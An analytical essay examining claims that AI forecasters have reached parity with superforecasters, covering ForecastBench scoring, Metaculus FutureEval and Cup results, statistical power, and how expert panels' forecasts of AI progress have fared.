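The best-known claim comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. The institute runs ForecastBench, and what parity means there depends on how it picks questions and calculates scores.

Each round now has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes from templates and public data series. One from September 2025 was whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before December 27 than in an average 30 days of the previous year. The other half are market questions, which the institute takes from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One of these was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

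In the question pool that Karger and colleagues listed for the first rounds, 3,220 of the 6,435 questions came from ACLED, a database of armed conflict and protest. With a simple random draw, about half the benchmark would have tested predictions of riot and battle counts. The organizers instead draw equally from each source. With five data sources, ACLED should supply about a fifth of the dataset questions, or a tenth of all questions in a round. This mix is more sensible, but it is still the organizers' choice, and it would favor a system that is unusually good with stock prices or Wikipedia records.

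Forecasters also answer each dataset question for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. A round can therefore produce 2,000 forecasts from 250 dataset questions, and a question's outcomes after 30 and 90 days often depend on the same trend. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that most questions resolved so far are short-term.

The superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, and today's AI systems have answered different ones. To compare them, the institute adjusts each score for the difficulty of the question. For dataset questions it uses a regression like the one for Ana and Ben, in which models that answered overlapping sets of questions link the old rounds to the new. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger acknowledged in *How well can large language models predict the future?* in October 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, then the best model,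 had answered none of the superforecasters' questions, so the comparison was entirely extrapolated.

For market questions, the institute subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due from the forecaster's squared error. Suppose the price was 80% and the event didn't happen, so the market's squared error was 0.64. A forecaster who said 70% has a squared error of 0.49 and an adjusted score of −0.15. A negative adjusted score means the forecaster did better than the market.

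The leaderboard shows these results as a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100.

A perfect forecaster gets 100, and someone who always says 50% gets 50. An average Brier score of 0.09 becomes 70, and 0.04 becomes 80. The conversion doesn't change the forecasters' ranking.

### The parity finding and Good Judgment's reply

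AI systems are quickly catching up with superforecasters on this benchmark. In the first comparison, in 2024, superforecasters beat the best language model by a statistically significant margin (p < 0.001). In October 2025 they still led, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for GPT-4.5 (lower is better). Bastani and colleagues extrapolated the trend and expected the best models to match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

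The institute announced probable parity four months before that central date. It tested whether each leading system could be as accurate as the superforecasters' median forecast. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for a system from the startup Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. If two forecasters were equally accurate, a p-value of 0.14 or lower would still occur by chance about one time in seven, so none of the four results is strong evidence of a difference.

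Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions alone. Another 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions. The institute thinks market questions are in some ways the better test because they often require judgment about one-off events, while dataset questions involve looking up data and calculating base rates, which suits language models.

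The institute cautioned in its post that the human forecasts dated from 2024, that the extrapolation grows less reliable with time, and that many of the confidence intervals overlapped substantially. It concluded that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

Good Judgment published *Not So Fast* eight days later. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial reason to dispute the finding, but some of its objections are sound. It mainly objects that AI systems keep improving while being compared with a single set of human forecasts from July 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, while Good Judgment's usual method relies on teams that discuss and revise theirs.

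The lack of teamwork probably made the human forecasts worse, but the baseline is the median of 39 superforecasters' forecasts, and a median is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts behind it. The lack of updating matters less, because AI systems also give only one forecast per market question. The human score is therefore best read as that of a good crowd working without discussion. It is probably better than a typical superforecaster's score, but worse than superforecasters can do at their best.

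Good Judgment also doubts that market questions test judgment. The institute's own examples of market questions included whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports and climate databases are as useful for these as for any dataset question. Two examples don't show how common such questions are, but they weaken the case for treating market questions as a test of a separate skill.

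As outside evidence, Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system did about as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the probability of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, but if the market price was 92%, the superforecasters' Brier score was better by only 0.0064. The test was a backtest, and because the Fed holds only eight scheduled meetings a year, it had too few questions to distinguish forecasters of similar skill.

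### What copying the market price would score

Good Judgment's most important objection is that models can copy market prices. ForecastBench's market questions come with a recent market price, and a model can get a respectable score by repeating it without forecasting anything. Bastani and colleagues had found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its instructions, and that it gave exactly the displayed price on 26 of 122 questions.

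In August 2026, the pseudonymous author Dominus used the benchmark's published code and 423,396 resolved forecasts to calculate the score for submitting the market price on the due date (*The Copier Line*, 2026). This price scores exactly zero on the adjusted scale because the institute subtracts the price's squared error from that of each forecast. To get the published index, the institute adds back the average squared error of those prices over the whole pool, which was 0.0769 in August. Submitting the due-date price would therefore score (1 − √0.0769) × 100 = 72.3 on the index.

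But the price shown to forecasters with each question was ten days older and slightly less accurate. On questions where both prices are known, its Brier score was 0.0843, against 0.0767 for the newer price. Adding that difference gives 70.93 for a forecaster who just repeats the price shown.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
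| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Repeating the displayed price | 70.9 |
| Repeating the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's top system | 76.6 |

The first two rows come from runs in which the institute gave its test models the same questions with and without the market price. The models barely beat a constant forecast of 50% without the price and did far better with it, though they would have scored better still by repeating the price. They had no news search, so the first row understates what a full forecasting system can do without the price. The comparison does show that a score of 68 on these questions can come almost entirely from the price.

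The superforecasters also saw the displayed price, and they used it. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." A fair comparison measures how much each side added to the price. Copying the price would have scored 70.93. The superforecasters scored 4.7 points above that and Cassi's system 5.7 points above it, so neither was merely copying. Most of the field added nothing, since 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored 70.93 or lower.

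Dominus also tested 527 entries individually. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction that limits false discoveries to 5%, 442 were significantly worse than the market price and none was significantly better. However, some of the 442 may have matched the price they were given. Dominus describes the test as a comparison with that price, but the adjusted scores use the later price from the due date. An entry that copied the price it was given would have an adjusted score about 0.008 worse than zero, and over thousands of questions that small gap could count as significant.

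The finding that none was better also does not rule out a real but moderate edge, because the correction for 527 tests is so strict that such an edge would have failed. Superforecasters beat the due-date price by 0.0173, with a 95% interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354, on only 57 resolved questions. Even if theirs had been the strongest result of all, they would have needed a lead of about 0.032 to pass, equal to almost a third of the market's error.

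Cassi's system beat the due-date price by 0.0220, with an interval from 0.0055 to 0.0403. Dominus argues that the intervals for Cassi's system and the superforecasters need no correction, because other people had singled out both before the analysis. The argument is good in the case of the superforecasters, whom the institute recruited as its expert baseline before anyone had scored a forecast. It is weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute named because it already led the same leaderboard, mostly on the same questions, so winner's curse probably accounts for some of its lead.

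Even a real lead over these prices would not show that AI can beat markets on hard questions. About half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so there was often little left to forecast.

### How the human score fell without new forecasts

In April 2026 the superforecasters' score on market questions was 80.3, and the nearest AI system's was 75.8. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts since July 2024 and their adjusted score was unchanged at −0.0173.

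The drop comes from how the institute converts adjusted scores into the index. It adds the same average market error to everyone's adjusted score and recalculates that average as questions resolve. The questions that resolved between April and August were harder for the market, so the average rose by 37%.

| | April 9, 2026 | August 10, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error of market prices | 0.056 | 0.077 |
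| Superforecasters' adjusted score | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Superforecasters' Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Index for repeating the due-date price | 76.3 | 72.3 |

An AI system's August score and the superforecasters' April score are not directly comparable because they are on different scales. Even on a single date, the gap between two scores in index points depends on the current question pool. For example, the superforecasters' lead over the due-date price shrank from 4.0 points to 3.3 although the underlying scores did not change.

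This drift doesn't explain why an AI system overtook the human forecasters, because it affects everyone on the leaderboard. In April the best AI system scored 75.8, slightly below the 76.3 for repeating the due-date price. Cassi's system, submitted in May, scored clearly above that baseline. So the AI systems improved, while the human score fell because of the scale. Publishing the adjusted score next to the index, as Dominus recommends, would make it easy to tell real changes in performance from changes in the scale.

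The difficulty adjustment also assumes that beating the market by 0.017 was as hard in 2024 as it is now, and changing the scale doesn't fix this. If prices have become more accurate since then, perhaps because AI systems now trade in these markets, the same lead takes more skill today and the comparison is unfair to AI. If superforecasters have improved, perhaps by using AI for research, it is unfair to people. Only new human forecasts can settle this. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published results by early December. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July post as evidence that AI equals or beats top forecasters.

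### FutureEval's hidden forecasts and separate selection

Metaculus avoids the ageing baseline by asking people and AI systems the same questions in the same week. Its FutureEval tournaments compare automated forecasters, or bots, with ten Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus chooses for their past accuracy and clear explanations. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions that counted. The Pros answered 99 of them, drawn almost at random from each week's list.

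The Pros had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments, so Good Judgment's complaint about people working alone does not apply to them. The bots had only the last hour and a half of that period. They could not see the Pros' forecasts and copy them, but they could look up a market price where one existed.

Metaculus selected the bot team in a way that addresses the winner's curse. It ranked the bots on the questions that the Pros did not answer, took the top ten, and combined their forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. It then scored this team against the Pros on the questions both had answered. However, both sets of questions cover the same months, so a bot that was lucky about one large event could benefit on both.

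The head-to-head score on each question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability),

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. If the bots gave it 60% and the Pros 66%, the score is −9.5. Zero means that the teams did equally well, and negative scores mean the Pros did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages for all six seasons, and Metaculus published intervals for the first five:

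| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The last interval follows from Wilson's p-value of 0.935. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower, in relative terms, than the Pros did. A score of −1.25 means a probability about 1% lower.

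The improvement between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 is 18.8 points, or about four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be luck. Good Judgment wrote in July 2026 that the Pros had led every competition "by a large margin", which was true of the results published by then. The spring results, which Metaculus released in September, ended the pattern. The Pros and bots did not compete between those two seasons, so we can't tell from the scores whether the bots caught up gradually or suddenly.

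The average moved closer to zero from spring to summer, but the summer result is less precise, and Wilson's test found no significant change (p = 0.784). The last two rows are therefore not good evidence of a trend that will put the bots ahead next season.

In spring the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots' wins were larger. The bots were ahead on numerical questions (3.47) and behind on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02), though Metaculus warns that the samples for each type are small. Part of the numerical lead may come from the format. On questions such as how many aircraft Airbus will deliver in a month, a bot can put all its probability on whole numbers, while a person drawing a smooth curve on a screen cannot. Metaculus converts such questions to a fairer format when it notices the problem.

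Individual Pros still did better than individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten Pros ranked above every bot, and in summer four did. These rankings use total points, which penalizes missed questions. One bot in spring averaged 23.2 points per question, a higher average than six of the ten Pros, but came 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions.

### How many questions it takes to detect a small gap

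The spring interval also shows how large a gap the test could have detected. It extends 3.62 points either side of the average, or 1.98 standard errors for 99 questions. The standard error is therefore 1.82 points, and the standard deviation of the score on a single question is 1.82 × √99, or about 18 points.

Suppose the Pros were really one point better. An organizer who wants an 80% chance of detecting this, using the usual 5% two-sided test, needs

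(1.96 + 0.84)² × 18² ÷ 1² ≈ 2,600 questions.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. At 99 questions a season and three seasons a year, collecting the required questions would take almost nine years. Both the bots and the Pros would have changed by then, so the test would no longer measure a single gap between them.

The required number of questions is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. About 100 questions are enough to detect a five-point gap, so one season of FutureEval could reliably have detected the large human leads of 2025 but has little chance of detecting a lead of one or two points. The estimate of 2,600 is optimistic because it assumes independent questions, and a design effect of 2 would double it. Scores also varied more in summer than in spring. If summer also had about 100 shared questions, the same calculation gives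 roughly 8,000.

Adding questions would help, but Pros are expensive and each question takes them time. Metaculus could instead choose questions on which good forecasters are likely to disagree, since a question on which both teams say 97% provides almost no evidence about which team is better. It would have to choose them before seeing either team's forecasts, and the result would apply to contested questions rather than typical ones.

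### What a place in the Metaculus Cup shows

The Metaculus Cup is open to both people and bots. Alexander calls it the World Cup of forecasting and says it has about fifty questions a season, such as who will win an election in Nepal. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. AI systems took the top two places in the summer cup, which ended in September. AFP reported in October 2026 that no AI had won before.

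Rank in the cup depends on coverage as well as accuracy. Entrants accumulate peer scores, but earn nothing for questions they skip or for the time before their first forecast. Someone who answers every question on the first day and updates often can therefore finish above a more accurate forecaster who answers half of them. This rule suits bots because they can answer every question and keep updating without breaks. That coverage is useful to anyone who wants forecasts, but a bot's higher rank doesn't necessarily mean it has better judgment on a given question.

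Counting all the entrants makes a high rank look more impressive than it is. More than 1,100 people entered the spring cup, but only 54 forecast more than three-quarters of the questions. One of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd both overall and among those 54, which puts it in the top 3% of all entrants but in the bottom half of the smaller group.

The margins between the leaders are small compared with the effect of luck. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows the summer standings on August 20, about a month before the end. A bot led with 661 points, two people followed with 621 and 588, and two more bots had 557 and 533. If the gap between two leading entrants has a standard deviation of 18 points per question, as it did between the two teams in spring, then its standard deviation over 50 independent questions is about 128 points, which is as large as the gap between first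 and fifth place. Two individual entrants' scores probably differ more than two averaged teams' scores, so the real standard deviation is likely larger.

The more serious bots entered, the less surprising it is that bots took both top places. Suppose 54 equally good forecasters answered most of the questions. If 10 were bots, bots would take the top two places by luck 3% of the time. If 20 were bots, it would happen 13% of the time. Bots that use similar models also tend to be right on the same questions, which makes a double win more likely than these percentages.

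De Neufville, who works with Preseen, says cup results are more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head contests. He adds that top human forecasters already use AI for research, so the cup at least partly compares AI systems with people assisted by AI. A year earlier he argued that AI could not compete, but he now thinks it is close to top human performance. He attributes much of its advantage to the amount of research it can do. For one cup question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the pope's travels.

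Repeated good results from the same developer are stronger evidence of forecasting skill than a single win. Cassi had the top AI system on ForecastBench, the sixth-ranked bot in the spring FutureEval tournament and the fourth-placed entry in the August cup standings. Luck in one cup could not explain all three results, although the versions may have differed and the tests overlap in time.

### No detected difference and practical equality

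A finding of no significant difference between two forecasters does not show that they are equally good, though it is often described that way. A test with five questions would find no significant difference between almost any two forecasters. Metaculus warned against reading its spring result as a tie.

To show that two forecasters are equal for practical purposes, an organizer can decide in advance on the largest gap that would not matter, then check whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that gap in either direction. Suppose the gap is five head-to-head points. The spring interval runs from −4.3 to 1.8, so the bots pass. The summer interval runs from about −5.6 to 5.0, so they narrowly fail, although the summer average was closer to zero. Combining the two seasons, with more weight on the more precise one, gives an average of −1.0 and an interval of −3.6 to 1.6. This is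 good evidence that the Pros' lead is below four points, but not evidence that it is zero.

On ForecastBench's market questions, Cassi's adjusted score is 0.005 better than the superforecasters'. If the two margins of error are independent, the 95% interval runs from 0.029 better to 0.020 worse. Either difference would be larger than the superforecasters' 0.017 lead over the market, so the data are consistent with a large difference in either direction.

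Together, the three tests show that the best AI systems now forecast about as well as small groups of top human forecasters on public questions with clear criteria that resolve within a few months. FutureEval is the strongest evidence, because both sides answered the same questions at the same time and Metaculus chose the bots based on other questions. The evidence that AI has improved rapidly since mid-2025 is stronger than the evidence that it now equals these forecasters. The tests support the "equal" in Alexander's "equal or beat", but they do not show that AI beats the best people, because that claim rests mainly on one cup and on a ForecastBench lead well within the margin of error.

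The result applies to specialized systems and teams of them. In summer 2026 the combined forecast of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the Pros, far behind the top ten. Metaculus also enters bots that give a leading model some news and one standard prompt, and the best of these came 18th in spring. An ordinary chatbot asked for a probability is unlikely to match the accuracy of the winning systems.

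The tests also don't show how well AI would do with no market price to start from and little published information, as with many questions that companies and governments ask. Alexander lists conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash, among the remaining challenges. Long-term questions, which include most questions about the future of AI, are a larger gap. Karger and colleagues have collected forecasts for dates up to ten years ahead, but the first three-year forecasts, made in July 2024, will not come due until July 2027.

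## Scoring expert panels on AI progress

The live tests can't yet show how well anyone forecasts AI several years ahead, but an older expert panel offers some evidence. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and the deadlines for some of those questions have now passed. A panel like this is hard to score because outcomes in a fast-moving field tend to be correlated, so members who misjudge the pace of AI once will get many AI questions wrong.

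### Four AI results from the 2022 tournament

Superforecasters and experts first forecast alone, then discussed the questions within their own group, and finally debated them in mixed groups. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organizers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. Everyone stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

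By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The total of 172 probably counts each part and date separately, since *The Returns to Science* counts only 59 questions, so several of the 38 may share a topic. They covered weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture as well as AI. For four AI results, the institute gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

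| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, the superforecasters especially. The product of the four probabilities in each column is about 65 times as large for the experts as for the superforecasters. This would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better if the results were independent, but all four depended on how fast AI models improved after 2022. If they were one event measured four times, the ratio would be about 2.8, the geometric mean of the four separate ratios.

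Correlation matters just as much for judging whether the superforecasters were badly calibrated. Suppose each percentage is the chance a group gave to progress at least as fast as what happened. For a calibrated forecaster, each percentage is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%. Four independent percentages would average as low as the superforecasters' 9.7% about once in a thousand times, but four that always moved together would do so 9.7% of the time. For the experts' average of 24.6%, the chances are 4% and 25%. The true chances are somewhere between these extremes, so the superforecasters' AI forecasts look poor, but the experts might have been unlucky.

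The expert figures may also depend on very few people. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the institute, reports that only five domain experts answered some of the long-term AI questions. On whether world economic output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100, the five gave a median probability of 25%. In a survey soon after the tournament, 23 domain experts gave a median of 5%.

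### Why the two groups tied overall

Across all 38 questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, about the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles. The gap was not statistically significant, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the groups as performing equally well.

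The two groups tied overall, but superforecasters did worse than experts on the four AI results and better on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, while the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air that year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes and experts expected 0.60 million, while the actual amount was 0.01 million.

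The groups' ranking can therefore depend on how many AI questions the organizer includes. Suppose experts lead by 0.3 standard deviations on AI questions and trail by 0.1 on everything else. They will win overall only if more than a quarter of the questions are about AI. An organizer can avoid this by scoring each field separately and fixing the fields' weights before seeing any results. Related AI questions still need the correction for correlated outcomes (the design effect).

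How well a panel appears to do also depends on the forecasts it is compared with. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to questions about unlikely events that didn't happen and quantities that moved slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change algorithm but not the trend algorithm.

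If the questions cover only AI benchmarks, a forecast of no change would be a very weak reference, because models improve every year. A panel that claims insight into AI should have to beat an extrapolated trend, which the organizer can calculate and publish on the day the forecasts are due.

### Accuracy and views on long-term risk

The tournament found no consistent relationship between how worried forecasters were about AI and how accurate they were, though many people had hoped it would show which group forecasts better. The correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was significant. The institute concludes that short-term accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose views on long-term risk are most credible.

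This null result would be likely even if a real relationship existed. Suppose forecasting skill and estimates of AI risk have a true correlation of 0.3, but only a fifth of the variation in people's scores on the 38 questions reflects lasting skill. The expected correlation between scores and risk estimates is then 0.3 × √0.2 = 0.13. With 169 participants, a test at the 5% level would detect a correlation of that size only about 40% of the time.

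More participants would make the estimated correlation more precise but would not add any outcomes. People who expect AI to advance quickly will score better on the AI questions if it does and worse if it stalls. If they are also the people who worry most about AI, even a strong correlation might reflect a single period of fast progress.

People can also agree about AI capabilities but disagree about risk. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, ran a pilot study with the institute in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress by 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When asked to assume that AI outperformed people on month-long research projects, the groups nearly agreed, at 20.5% and 18%. But for each of four extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, the experts' median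 was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. That gap remained even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration. The samples are tiny and the outcomes unknown, but the pilot suggests that scoring forecasts about capabilities might never resolve the disagreement about risk.

The tournament's next large batch of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. If he does, the outcome will favor the experts by a factor of nine, and if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09 (0.99 ÷ 0.91).

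### The researcher surveys of 2016 and 2022

Surveys of AI researchers cover more milestones than the tournament did. In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, asked 352 researchers when AI might learn to do 32 things, including the year by which each had a 50% chance of happening. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the answers in 2023 and at first found them astonishingly good. Six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six later. The only bad miss was the video game Angry Birds, which the researchers were 90% sure AI would master by then.

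He changed his mind after looking at the 2022 survey, which put the same questions to about 740 researchers, only 45 of whom had answered in 2016. These are some of the medians from both surveys:

| Milestone | Year reached, according to Alexander | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Write Python code for algorithms such as quicksort | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
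| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2022 | 2026 | 2032 |
| Write an essay for a high school history class | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Beat the best human Angry Birds players | Not yet in 2023 | 2020 | 2024 |

Nine milestones came earlier than the 2022 medians, and the researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of coming so early. AI had already reached at least three of the nine when the survey went out. The researchers may have doubted that anyone would ask about something that had already happened, so Alexander looked for milestones without this problem. About three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT reached five, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. Confusion therefore can't be the full explanation, but one product reached all five, so they are closer to one surprise than to five independent ones.

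Alexander suspects that respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever year it is. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the predicted date of the median milestone moved three years later, half as far as it would have moved if respondents had always given the same number of years. Someone who always says "in six or seven years" would have been right about history essays in 2016 and wrong in 2022. The 2016 survey's success was probably partly luck of this kind, which nobody could have detected from that survey alone.

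Question wording also changed the answers. In 2016 the researchers' median estimate for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2061. When Grace asked about every occupation instead of every task, the median was 2138. Answers also differed depending on whether the question fixed the probability or the year. Researchers gave 2020 as the year when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to classify images, but when asked for the probability that it could do so by 2026, they also said 50%.

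The tournament's participants were similarly inconsistent. Superforecasters gave a median probability of about 21% that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050. In the survey afterwards, they gave 13% to AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labor or transform the world as profoundly. The second definition may be stricter, and more people answered that question, but the probability was lower even though the deadline was 20 years later. Publishing only one of these answers would have made the panel look much surer than it was. Asking random halves of a panel two versions of the same question would show how much the forecast depends on the wording.

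### How milestones and deadlines shape the score

Every median forecast in the 2022 survey was for 2024 or later, so in 2023 a milestone could be graded only if it had arrived early. Suppose a perfectly calibrated panel gives each of 20 milestones a 10% chance of happening by 2023 and a 50% chance by 2027. In 2023 about two will have happened early and none will be late, so the panel will seem to have underestimated AI progress.

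Scoring every milestone on a fixed date removes this bias. In the 2022 survey, 8 of the 32 milestones arrived before the date by which the researchers gave them a 10% chance. If the panel were calibrated, we would expect at most about three to arrive that early, and the chance of a result this bad would be about 1% if the milestones were independent. ChatGPT accounted for five milestones, so they were not independent and the result is less surprising than that, but the forecasts still look too pessimistic.

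The count also depends on judgments about what AI had achieved. In his table for the 2016 survey, Alexander lists AI as able to transcribe accented speech as well as a person and to build a 3D model from a video, but in his table for the 2022 survey he marks both as not yet achieved. Under the second grading, the number of milestones that beat the 2016 forecasts falls from six to four.

Organizers choose milestones that still look uncertain, usually benchmarks on which current models do badly. The best score on a fixed benchmark can rise but not fall, so a forecaster who expects little change can err only by underestimating progress. A repeated survey can have the opposite bias if it drops each milestone once AI reaches it, because the remaining ones proved unexpectedly hard. Grace avoided this problem by keeping the old milestones, which also revealed how little many respondents knew about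 recent progress.

Questions with short deadlines resolve first, and forecasters who expect little to happen tend to score well on them. An event with a 3% chance each year has a 9% chance of happening within three years but a 57% chance within 28. A forecaster who said in 2022 that the event had almost no chance of happening by 2025 or by 2050 would probably score well in 2025, when only the first forecast could be scored. The tournament's first 38 results are therefore weak evidence of how accurate its forecasts for the middle of the century are.

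### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI over three years. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The expert group is much larger than the handful of AI experts in the 2022 tournament, and more varied because it includes economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists.

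The panel's eighth wave, in 2026, was the first to repeat an earlier question, about AI's impact on society by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Such repeats can show whether people change their forecasts after being surprised, but the institute does not appear to have published accuracy scores for the panel by early December 2026.

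Once the questions resolve, scores should cover individual panelists as well as the median. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median benchmark forecasts were low, but a quarter of superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of the hard problems in a programming benchmark by 2030. The institute wants to identify the most accurate panelists and see what else they believe. This is a good plan if it retests them on later questions, because everyone who simply expected fast progress could score well if progress is fast.

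Critics objected that a question in the first wave described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 but offered nothing slower. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots could make coffee in some homes. A co-author of the report replied that panelists had to pick the best match, so "slow" included anything slower. This settles what the option meant, but offering three ambitious scenarios may still have made fast progress seem normal.

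A second objection was to how the Forecasting Research Institute reported the answers. Panelists had predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, and the experts' average for rapid progress was 23%. The institute at first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but after criticism it changed the wording in its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

The difference affects how the question can be scored. Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 51% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone votes "rapid", and a 49% chance that nobody will. The panelist's best answer is 51% if the score is the squared error, but 100% if it is the absolute error. The answers can be read as probabilities only if panelists knew they would be scored by squared error and expected a nearly unanimous vote.

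### Do forecasters fail at AI in particular?

According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Alexander cites this as an example of a forecast that was too low.

One such example is weak evidence of a fault. Calibrated forecasters who make 14 independent forecasts of 5% are more likely than not to see at least one event happen. A reader would need the other forecasts that the same people made about AI that summer to judge the example.

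The argument for a systematic fault is that forecasters repeatedly underestimate AI progress. Alexander writes that top forecasters have done so every year and that techniques that work in other fields seem to fail for AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked forecasts of benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. Both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress, and scores on the MATH benchmark were in the far upper tail of their forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that both groups also underestimated progress in the 18 months to October 2026, with superforecasters further off than AI experts.

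Using the wrong base rate could cause a fault of this kind. Hadshar's summary of the 2022 tournament describes teams split between people who extended the latest trends and others who took a longer view and pointed to some 75 years of overoptimistic predictions about AI. Superforecasters are used to questions on which the longer view is usually right. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that some forecasters did well on AI capabilities by taking trend lines seriously even when the results sounded like science fiction. The same people did worse on politics and culture. If that is right, predicting AI capabilities requires a different method but is not unusually hard.

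Some of the experts Alexander spoke to don't think there is a problem, and the correlation between outcomes gives their view some support. The four tournament results, the five ChatGPT milestones and many of Steinhardt's benchmarks all reflect the surprising success of large language models in the early 2020s. A good forecaster who underestimated that one development could have looked bad on every question it affected.

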